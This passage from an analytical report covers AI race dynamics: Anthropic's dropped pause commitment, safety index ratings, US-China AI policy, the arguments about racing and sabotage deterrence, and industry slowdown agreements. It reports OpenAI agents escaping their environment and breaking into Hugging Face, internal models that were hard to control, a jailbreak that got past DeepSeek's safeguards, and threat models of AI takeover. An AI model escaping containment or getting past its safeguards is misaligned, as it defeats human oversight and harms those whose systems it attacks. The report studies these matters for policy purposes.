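The timing suggests another motive. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Under the old policy, if a model could do that work, Anthropic had to argue in detail that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy dropped this threshold and kept a higher one. Similarly, in May 2025, Anthropic removed its most capable insiders from the list of thieves that a new security standard had to stop, and brought the standard into force later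 that month. The technical reasons it gave for that change may well be sound.

One would expect a company under competitive pressure to relax its standards just before they start to cost money. But a company with no rivals would also be tempted to drop an expensive rule that it had written before knowing what it would require.

Williams and Freund initially disliked Anthropic's new policy but came to view it more favorably, because Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and the old policy had given it a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold with burdensome requirements. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. They still see a loss, because a frank report about high risks will not attract the public scrutiny that releasing a model in breach of a clear promise would have.

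In place of the old promise, Anthropic made some commitments that depend on what its rivals do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
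| A rival has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A promise to match careful rivals is useful in a stag hunt. But Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, the case that most worries people who model AI races. It does promise to delay while it leads, but that promise ends once a rival gets close.

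Other companies have moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that independent reviewers found weaker or missing pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It is hard to say who influenced whom, because OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise, but Anthropic's own exception was older than OpenAI's clause.

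### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a race to the top, in which rivals copied its safeguards and governments later made them compulsory. In a post about the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) judges that this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same ideas. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

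But those companies may not have been copying Anthropic. The research organisation METR had introduced the general idea, and governments wanted such policies too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. In *Two Anthropics*, the investment writer Dubach argues that the large developers may have arrived at similar frameworks separately, which makes the idea of a race to the top hard to disprove. The filters are better evidence than the documents, because a filter costs money to run and sometimes blocks legitimate customers.

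Cost probably limits how far a race to the top can go. Anthropic promises to try to match a rival's better safeguard only if it can do so at a similar cost. It found its current protections affordable. However, it cites a RAND report's judgement that the strongest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is not yet possible and would probably need help from government agencies. Developers may therefore copy each other's cheap safeguards but not the expensive ones, which they will need most as models become more dangerous.

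Business customers give developers another reason to be careful. Dubach lists Pfizer, Novo Nordisk and the insurer AIG among Anthropic's clients. Companies in regulated industries have a lot to lose from a model that invents facts or leaks records. Anthropic leads in sales to businesses and also has the highest safety rating. But Dubach thinks these clients chose Anthropic through ordinary product comparisons. They probably reward developers more for reducing mistakes in insurance claims than for lowering the chance of catastrophe.

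Anthropic has also kept one standard despite being penalised for it. The US Department of Defense asked it to drop a contractual ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to Dubach, a judge temporarily blocked the department's actions in March 2026. This case is evidence that competition doesn't always make developers abandon their standards, but it is unusual. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, reports in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

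### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic finished a model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to sell it to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

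A leading developer that holds back a powerful product does not fit the simplest account of a race, in which every developer releases as soon as it can. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on one such product, Mythos, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the danger was not just a marketing claim. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, although it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding new ones.

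Anthropic had less to lose by holding back than a company in a close race would have had, because few customers could have found an equally good model elsewhere. It also delayed only the general release and kept developing new models, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy a leader slows its development until its rival catches up.

The general release came about two months after the limited one, well under seven months, so Anthropic did not wait for the trend to catch up with Mythos Preview. It may have released Fable 5 because the new safeguards were ready, or because it feared losing sales to the next strong model from OpenAI or Google. The dates are consistent with either motive, but an internal record of when Anthropic judged the safeguards adequate would help distinguish them.

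The US government, as well as rivals, affected the timing of releases that summer. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the government asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. It then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A company's caution during this period may therefore reflect government requests more than its own standards.

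### Whether trailing firms do less

In formal race models, developers that are behind often take more risks, and safety ratings offer a rough check on whether real developers do the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has independent experts rate nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. In the summer edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports scores of 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek, both failing grades. Mistral, the leading French developer, also failed and came last.

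The three strongest developers thus had the three best ratings. If strength and safety were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 84, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But factors other than competitive position may explain the pattern. The strongest companies are also the richest, and can more easily pay for testers and long reports. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they cared about safety, so Anthropic would probably rate well even if it trailed.

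Changes over time fit the prediction less well. In the previous edition, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). By the summer of 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh, although both were trying to catch up with the same three leaders. The race game played by online volunteers also gave little evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

The index also measures effort and openness more than results. Its reviewers rely on public documents and a company survey, which three of the eight companies did not answer for the earlier edition. eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs. The institute publishes the index partly to counter competitive pressure by exposing companies to criticism, which could improve the conduct the index measures. It is therefore not a neutral observer of competition.

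### Whether standards fell when the gap narrowed

If rivalry drives standards down, we would expect developers to relax them when competitors get closer and tighten them when they have a comfortable lead. Five of the best-known changes in standards provide mixed evidence for this pattern.

| Date | What the developer did | Competition at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI loosened its framework amid reports of shorter tests | DeepSeek had released a model similar to o1 three months earlier |
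| May 2025 | Anthropic brought stronger protections into force | The leading developers were close together |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Anthropic was growing very quickly |
| April 2026 | Anthropic held back Mythos Preview | It had a lead in exploiting software flaws |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused part of its development | It was weeks away from releasing GPT-6 Astra |

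OpenAI's changes in 2025 and the restraint over Mythos fit the prediction. Anthropic's stronger protections of May 2025 do not, because it introduced them during a close race. Its change of February 2026 is hard to classify. By Dubach's figures, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years, and investors had just valued it at $380 billion. It was gaining on its rivals, but a company growing that fast also has more to lose from a pause.

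In August 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI then paused some of its work on new frontier models. These events had little to do with which company was ahead. Earlier that year, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI's pause is only a small exception, because it was partial and GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. It resembles the pauses after the Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 disasters.

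These five changes are also too few for a statistical test, and the sample is biased. Journalists and researchers noticed these changes, but they would rarely report that a company had tested a model for the usual length of time.

### Changes that came from law

Some improvements that look voluntary are partly legal duties. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic has a similar document, and in 2026 it introduced regular Risk Reports, which cover the dangers of its models as a whole, including some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund credit Anthropic with going further than its rivals here, but note that the reports contain much the same information that California's law and the European code already call for.

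The law and the race to the top have helped each other. Companies showed that safety frameworks were practical, and lawmakers then required frontier developers to publish them. Because the rule applies to all frontier developers, none of them loses customers to a rival that doesn't publish a framework. But a duty to publish a framework does little to make it strict. California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law only required the company to explain the change.

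Mistral's rating is a reason not to expect too much from disclosure rules. The company is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, yet it has the lowest rating. The reviewers may be judging voluntary practices that European law does not cover, or the law may have had too little time to work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now thinks that transparency is no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models, and compares this to the FAA's regulation of aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes make the comparison less reassuring, since the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. Amodei's proposal would be stronger if the testers did not depend on the developers for income or information.

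Companies have also resisted binding rules. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member quoted by Axios, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. These claims can both be true, because a company may want to be careful and also want to choose its own auditors.

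### The criticism of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It mainly accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its February decision to drop the promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

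The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different complaints. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also signed, although his institute's reviewers had just ranked Anthropic first, with a grade of C+. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because the most careful company in an industry can still not be careful enough.

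Anthropic has already answered the charge of racing in its policy, arguing that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would lead, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Whether this argument holds depends on how many developers believe it. If each of five companies thinks it is the most careful, all five will keep going, and at least four will be wrong. Tan's model, in which each player trusts its own AI more than a rival's, has the same result.

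Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

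If the report is right, the companies were withholding products they could have sold, which is evidence of restraint. But a company can hold back a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. That kind of race would not show up in safety ratings or release dates. Fudenberg and Koh describe this problem in their model of secret development. Developers should be judged by what they train as well as what they sell because, as Anthropic points out, an internal model can also be dangerous.

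Some AI company insiders think the race itself is the problem. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, supported Coxon's warning but believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Their disagreement suggests that even insiders cannot easily tell how much safer Anthropic would be without rivals.

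### Why there is no comparison group

Bennett and colleagues could compare competing garages with ones that had no customers to lose. Nobody can make this comparison for frontier developers, because all of them have rivals and there is only one AI industry to observe. Developers under more pressure also differ from the others in wealth, nationality and leadership, so when one of them cuts a test short, researchers cannot tell whether it would have done the same without rivals.

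Researchers could instead track each developer over time to see whether its testing gets shorter in the weeks after a rival launches a stronger model. For every model, they would need to know when training ended, when testers received it, when the company released it and when the safety report appeared.

Even with good records, researchers could detect only large effects of competition. Suppose testing takes 30 days on average, with a standard deviation of 15 days. With 16 releases that closely followed a rival's launch and 16 that did not, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the average to 15 days. To have the same chance of detecting a fall to 25 days, they would need more than 140 releases of each kind, far more than the frontier developers have produced.

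Government requests to limit a model's release can also help show whether competition shortens testing. When officials asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, its competitors faced less pressure for a few weeks. If they used that time to test for longer, that would suggest rivalry had been cutting their tests short. If their schedules did not change, each company's internal deadlines would seem a more likely cause of short tests.

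Internal messages would be the best evidence of developers' motives, as they were when congressional investigators examined Boeing. An email showing that a company moved up a launch because Google was about to announce a model would be better evidence of how competition affects developers than a year of safety ratings. Courts and legislatures can demand such records, but they usually do so only after an accident.

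## How rivalry between the United States and China has shaped AI rules

American officials often cite China as their reason for rejecting or removing a rule, while AI companies seldom admit that a rival made them cut a test short. The influence of rivalry is therefore easier to trace in governments than in companies. Its influence on governments may also look larger than it is, because politicians who dislike regulation for other reasons still have an incentive to cite China.

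### What the United States did to stay ahead

In January 2025, President Trump cancelled President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. The AI Action Plan, released in July, told agencies to cut "red tape" and to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a voluntary federal guide to AI risks. On the same day, Trump ordered faster permits for large data centres, generally those needing more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for the plants and power lines that supply them.

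State laws were harder to remove. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Arbel and Tokson quote advertisements supporting the ban, which warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered too burdensome.

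The US armed forces made the trade-off between speed and safety most openly. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered them to build AI into a range of military systems. Arbel and Tokson report that he considered moving too slowly a bigger risk than using AI that is not fully aligned with human goals.

These measures differ a great deal in what they mean for safety.

| Measure | What it removes | Bearing on serious AI accidents |
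|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Months of environmental review | Little directly, though more computing power brings stronger models sooner |
| Edits to the federal risk guide | Mentions of misinformation, diversity and climate change | Little |
| End of Biden's reporting rule | The government's view of large training runs and safety tests | Removes a safeguard |
| Limits on state laws | Duties such as publishing a safety framework | Removes a safeguard unless a federal law replaces it |
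| Hegseth's order | Time to check military AI before using it | Removes a safeguard |

A country could adopt the first two measures and keep strict rules for dangerous models, so wanting to outbuild China does not by itself require weaker safety rules. State laws are the most debatable entry. Companies fairly complain that fifty different laws could cost a lot without making anyone safer. But Congress had no federal standard ready to replace the state laws, and those of California and New York contain some of the few binding safety duties on American frontier developers.

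The Action Plan also called for some protections: government testing of frontier models for national security risks, more research on understanding and controlling AI, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a virus.

In September 2026, after leading AI companies had begun asking for limits, House Speaker Mike Johnson explained why Congress would not impose them. He told CNN that China "will overlap us" if the government starts regulating AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also said Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later, he rejected the idea of an international regulator and said the companies could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters,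 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

Johnson's position has a gap. If all the American companies slowed down voluntarily, the United States would lose as much of its lead over China as it would under a law. If that loss is acceptable when companies choose it, it cannot be a decisive objection to a moratorium. Leaving the choice to companies makes a slowdown less likely, because each company fears falling behind the others.

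Arbel and Tokson suspect that the race gives companies a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Lobbyists certainly used China to argue for getting rid of state laws, and they would probably have opposed those laws even if China had no AI industry. Rivalry also doesn't always determine policy. In the summer of 2026, the same administration asked Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict their new models, even though this held back American products.

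### China's rules

China regulated chatbots earlier than the United States did. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. Another rule, in force since September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated content.

China's rules for generative AI mainly protect the government's control over information. Models must uphold "core socialist values", but this requirement doesn't address whether they could help someone build a weapon. The rules cover services offered to the public and exempt research and internal use, so a company can train a dangerous model without breaking them. The government also softened the rules before they took effect. An early draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data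 was accurate, while the final version only requires them to take steps to improve its accuracy. Competition is a likely reason for the change, since Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, but companies had also pointed out that nobody could meet the original requirement.

Chinese officials have since given more attention to severe risks. On 3 November 2026, the national planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If these standards cover training as well as release, they will apply to the internal models that the 2023 rules leave out. That month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who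 studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

An essay in a party journal signals what officials may discuss but does not bind any company. Chinese developers' published practices are still weak, as DeepSeek's failing grade in the AI Safety Index suggests. Even so, the essay makes it harder to argue that China would never consider restraint.

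Both governments also use safety to compete for influence. Three days after the American Action Plan appeared in July 2025, China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation. President Xi Jinping repeated the call for shared rules and technical standards in July 2026. A country that writes the standards can favour its own companies, which is also a stated aim of the American plan.

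American officials present Chinese models as unsafe. In the autumn of 2025, the US government's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The testers worked for a government that wanted customers to choose American products, but the gap is large and other researchers could repeat the test. This kind of rivalry could push firms to compete on safety, since DeepSeek can answer the criticism only by improving its safeguards or disproving the result. It is less likely to help with dangers that testers cannot easily demonstrate to customers.

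### The case for getting there first

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the United States racing to build superintelligence before China. He expected AI to automate AI research and quickly lead to superintelligence, which would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He argued that if China got there first, the survival of free countries would be at stake. The idea has support in government. In the same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

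*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out four assumptions behind the case for racing before arguing against it: that someone can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that it matters a great deal which country this is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters of a race also argue that it would bring the benefits of safe AGI, such as new medicines, earlier. They add that researchers may need powerful models to learn how to make such models safe, so slowing down would delay safety research as well.

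Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a lead gives a country time to make its AI safe. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous model, while one two months ahead cannot. This fits the formal models in which close races are the most dangerous. But the country has to keep its lead until it needs to stop, and then be willing to give up part of it.

A lead in AI is hard to keep when rivals can steal or copy the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3, while stopping the most capable states would take level 5. Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic found three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. If Chinese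 companies can follow American ones that closely, faster American research also speeds up Chinese research.

The United States would find it difficult to use its lead over China for safety because the lead belongs to a company. Suppose the best American company is a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of another American company. If it pauses for six months, it stays ahead of China but loses its market to the American rival. Only a common rule for American developers would let the country use its lead for safety, and Johnson rejects such a rule, arguing that it would lose the lead. Aschenbrenner avoided this problem by expecting the government to take over AI development.

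### How a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' assumptions but argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let one state overpower a nuclear-armed rival, the rival has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished, by force if necessary. The state building it could avoid this danger only if it could keep such an enormous project secret, or if the rival did not understand the stakes or thought it could still win the race. In the last case the race is close, so the state might lose.

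Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about losing control of AI. A machine able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. And a project that moved too fast for rivals to respond would leave its own engineers little time to notice mistakes. Even if the engineers kept control, the few people in charge of the system would hold enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably end liberal democracy in the winning country.

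Some researchers conclude that states face a *trust dilemma* (also called a stag hunt), in which each would hold back if it could verify that the others were doing the same. They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would have no role in the wider economy. This part of the argument is weaker now, because the strongest models in 2026 come from companies that sell them to millions of customers, and an inspector could not easily tell a data centre that serves customers from one that trains a superintelligence.

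Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that safety tests are much less useful in a race, because learning that a model is dangerous does little good if nobody will stop developing it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each model before a stronger one replaces it. Faster AI may do the technical safety research more quickly, as a supporter of racing could argue, but it won't do much for an arms agreement or a new law, which depend on people persuading one another.

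They illustrate the choice with invented payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, and if both race, each gets 2. After counting the added dangers, they reduce that last payoff to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a country whose rival is racing gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Holding back becomes the better response to a racing rival only if a joint race is worse than defeat, for example because it carries a high enough chance of human extinction. They acknowledge this possibility but leave it out of the numbers. If a joint race had a payoff of −1, the game would be *Chicken*, in which each country wants the other to back down and may try to look reckless. Their case against racing therefore rests mostly on the claim that a country's own behaviour affects whether its rival races.

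This dispute depends on how large an advantage the leading country would gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would bring domination. If AI improves through many small steps, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country would also need factories and time to turn superior software into drones, ships and missiles. No AI system has yet enabled one nuclear power to disarm another, though that is weak evidence about much more capable future systems.

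A race is very dangerous if the winner would gain a decisive advantage, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give. If the advantage would be small, a few months' delay does little harm, and the government can weigh a safety rule's benefits against its drawbacks, as it does for medicines or cars. The case for racing is strongest when the advantage would be large enough to matter in a war but too small to provoke an attack. Much American policy seems intended to gain roughly this kind of advantage. Katzke and Futerman describe the dominant American view in 2024 as a wish to stay ahead in technology generally, and they do not show that this is self-defeating.

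### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposed another way to prevent a race. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state could begin by spying, then secretly damage training runs, then attack power supplies and finally bomb data centres. If each state knows the others can do this, none has much to gain from racing. They call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in it. To make it more stable, they suggest that states build data centres far from cities and make clear which projects would provoke which response.

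Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, expect a threatened state to attack. Katzke and Futerman treat this as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace.

States have sometimes sabotaged one another's dangerous projects. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. These attacks delayed the projects but persuaded neither government to give up. Iran replaced the centrifuges fairly quickly, and Iraq secretly started a larger nuclear programme after the bombing.

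States have been far more careful with powerful rivals. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, and they sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China now has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate, whereas it had none when the Americans were considering an attack. An American or Chinese leader might well doubt that the other would bomb a data centre.

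Both sides must also be able to see what would trigger the threatened sabotage. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for superintelligence may look like an ordinary training run until it succeeds. If states set the threshold for acting too low, they could start a war over a commercial product, and if they set it too high, they would act too late. Destroying buildings might also fail to erase a breakthrough in algorithms. Deterrence by sabotage would therefore need much of the same monitoring as a treaty. But unlike a treaty, it does not need the rival's consent, so it might give both governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

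### Whether China is in the same race

Some analysts think the United States is racing to build superintelligence while China is mainly trying to spread useful AI through its economy. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this view. It aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and sets no date for AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was already under way.

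Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the plan. DeepSeek's founder says AGI is the company's goal. In September 2025, the head of Alibaba described a path to superintelligence, and the company has promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (roughly $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. A government can want both widespread AI and the most powerful AI.

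Chip sales may be better evidence than speeches of how long China expects the contest to last. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can legally buy from the American company Nvidia is the H200, its second tier. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of them because it was building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind in making them. A country that expected the contest to end within two years would presumably buy every chip it could. China seems willing to lose some speed to depend less on the United States, which makes sense if it expects a long competition. However, Bessent was defending American export policy, and poor sales could also mean that buyers had other sources or feared that the US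 government would change the policy.

If the claim is right, an important reason for the United States to hurry is weaker than supporters of haste think, as it was during the missile gap. But the Chinese government may decide that it has to race too if it sees American officials pursuing dominance and American companies close to automating AI research.

### Where official talks stand

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

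In September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York and discussed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later in Washington, Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. The two leaders agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

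The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's official text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI". The difference is harmless in itself, but two governments that describe a one-page agreement differently may also disagree about what counts as an incident. In mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

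The channel could be valuable if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and broke into American banks, because a quick warning might persuade the US government that it was an accident. But a government that sends such a warning reveals that one of its companies has a powerful model and lost control of it, so each side may wait to send one until the damage is obvious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could speed up military decisions so much that leaders have no time for a call.

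Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries must compete while working together to reduce shared risks, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump, however, said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

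Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained what human involvement means or how anyone would check it. Without a definition, giving a commander five seconds to approve a machine's list of targets could count as human involvement. China's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, and Trump used the same summit to oppose global rules that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

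The United States and China kept competing throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the leaders met (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to test the détente. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. He also said that a lead for American companies was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

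So far, the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in major military decisions. None of these commitments slows either country's AI development, which is probably why the rivals could accept them so quickly. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they must also settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

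## Agreements among AI developers to slow down, and the charge of collusion

The agreements between the United States and China leave the pace of AI development to the companies. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American developers said publicly that the industry should slow down, and within a week some of their customers sued them for it.

### From a petition to a proposed limit

"Pacing the Frontier" was published in July as a statement by employees, but company leaders signed it too. On 28 July, a GitHub user posted a copy of the list of signers, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 entries, 93% of them for people who worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The list also included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped with the statement's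 wording.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could spread across the whole internet.

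Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, as Martin notes. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in and said it did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September and treat the July statement as an earlier stage of it. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

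Eleven days later, on 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

- controls on models during training and use, including controls against unintended hacking
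- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). But the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Some companies were already taking some of these steps. Nvidia, which sells more chips when developers hurry, could sign without risking any sales. Gan estimates that faster racing would cancel part of any benefit from the audits.

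*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". He went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from taking over AI research completely.

### A cure for a race or a cartel

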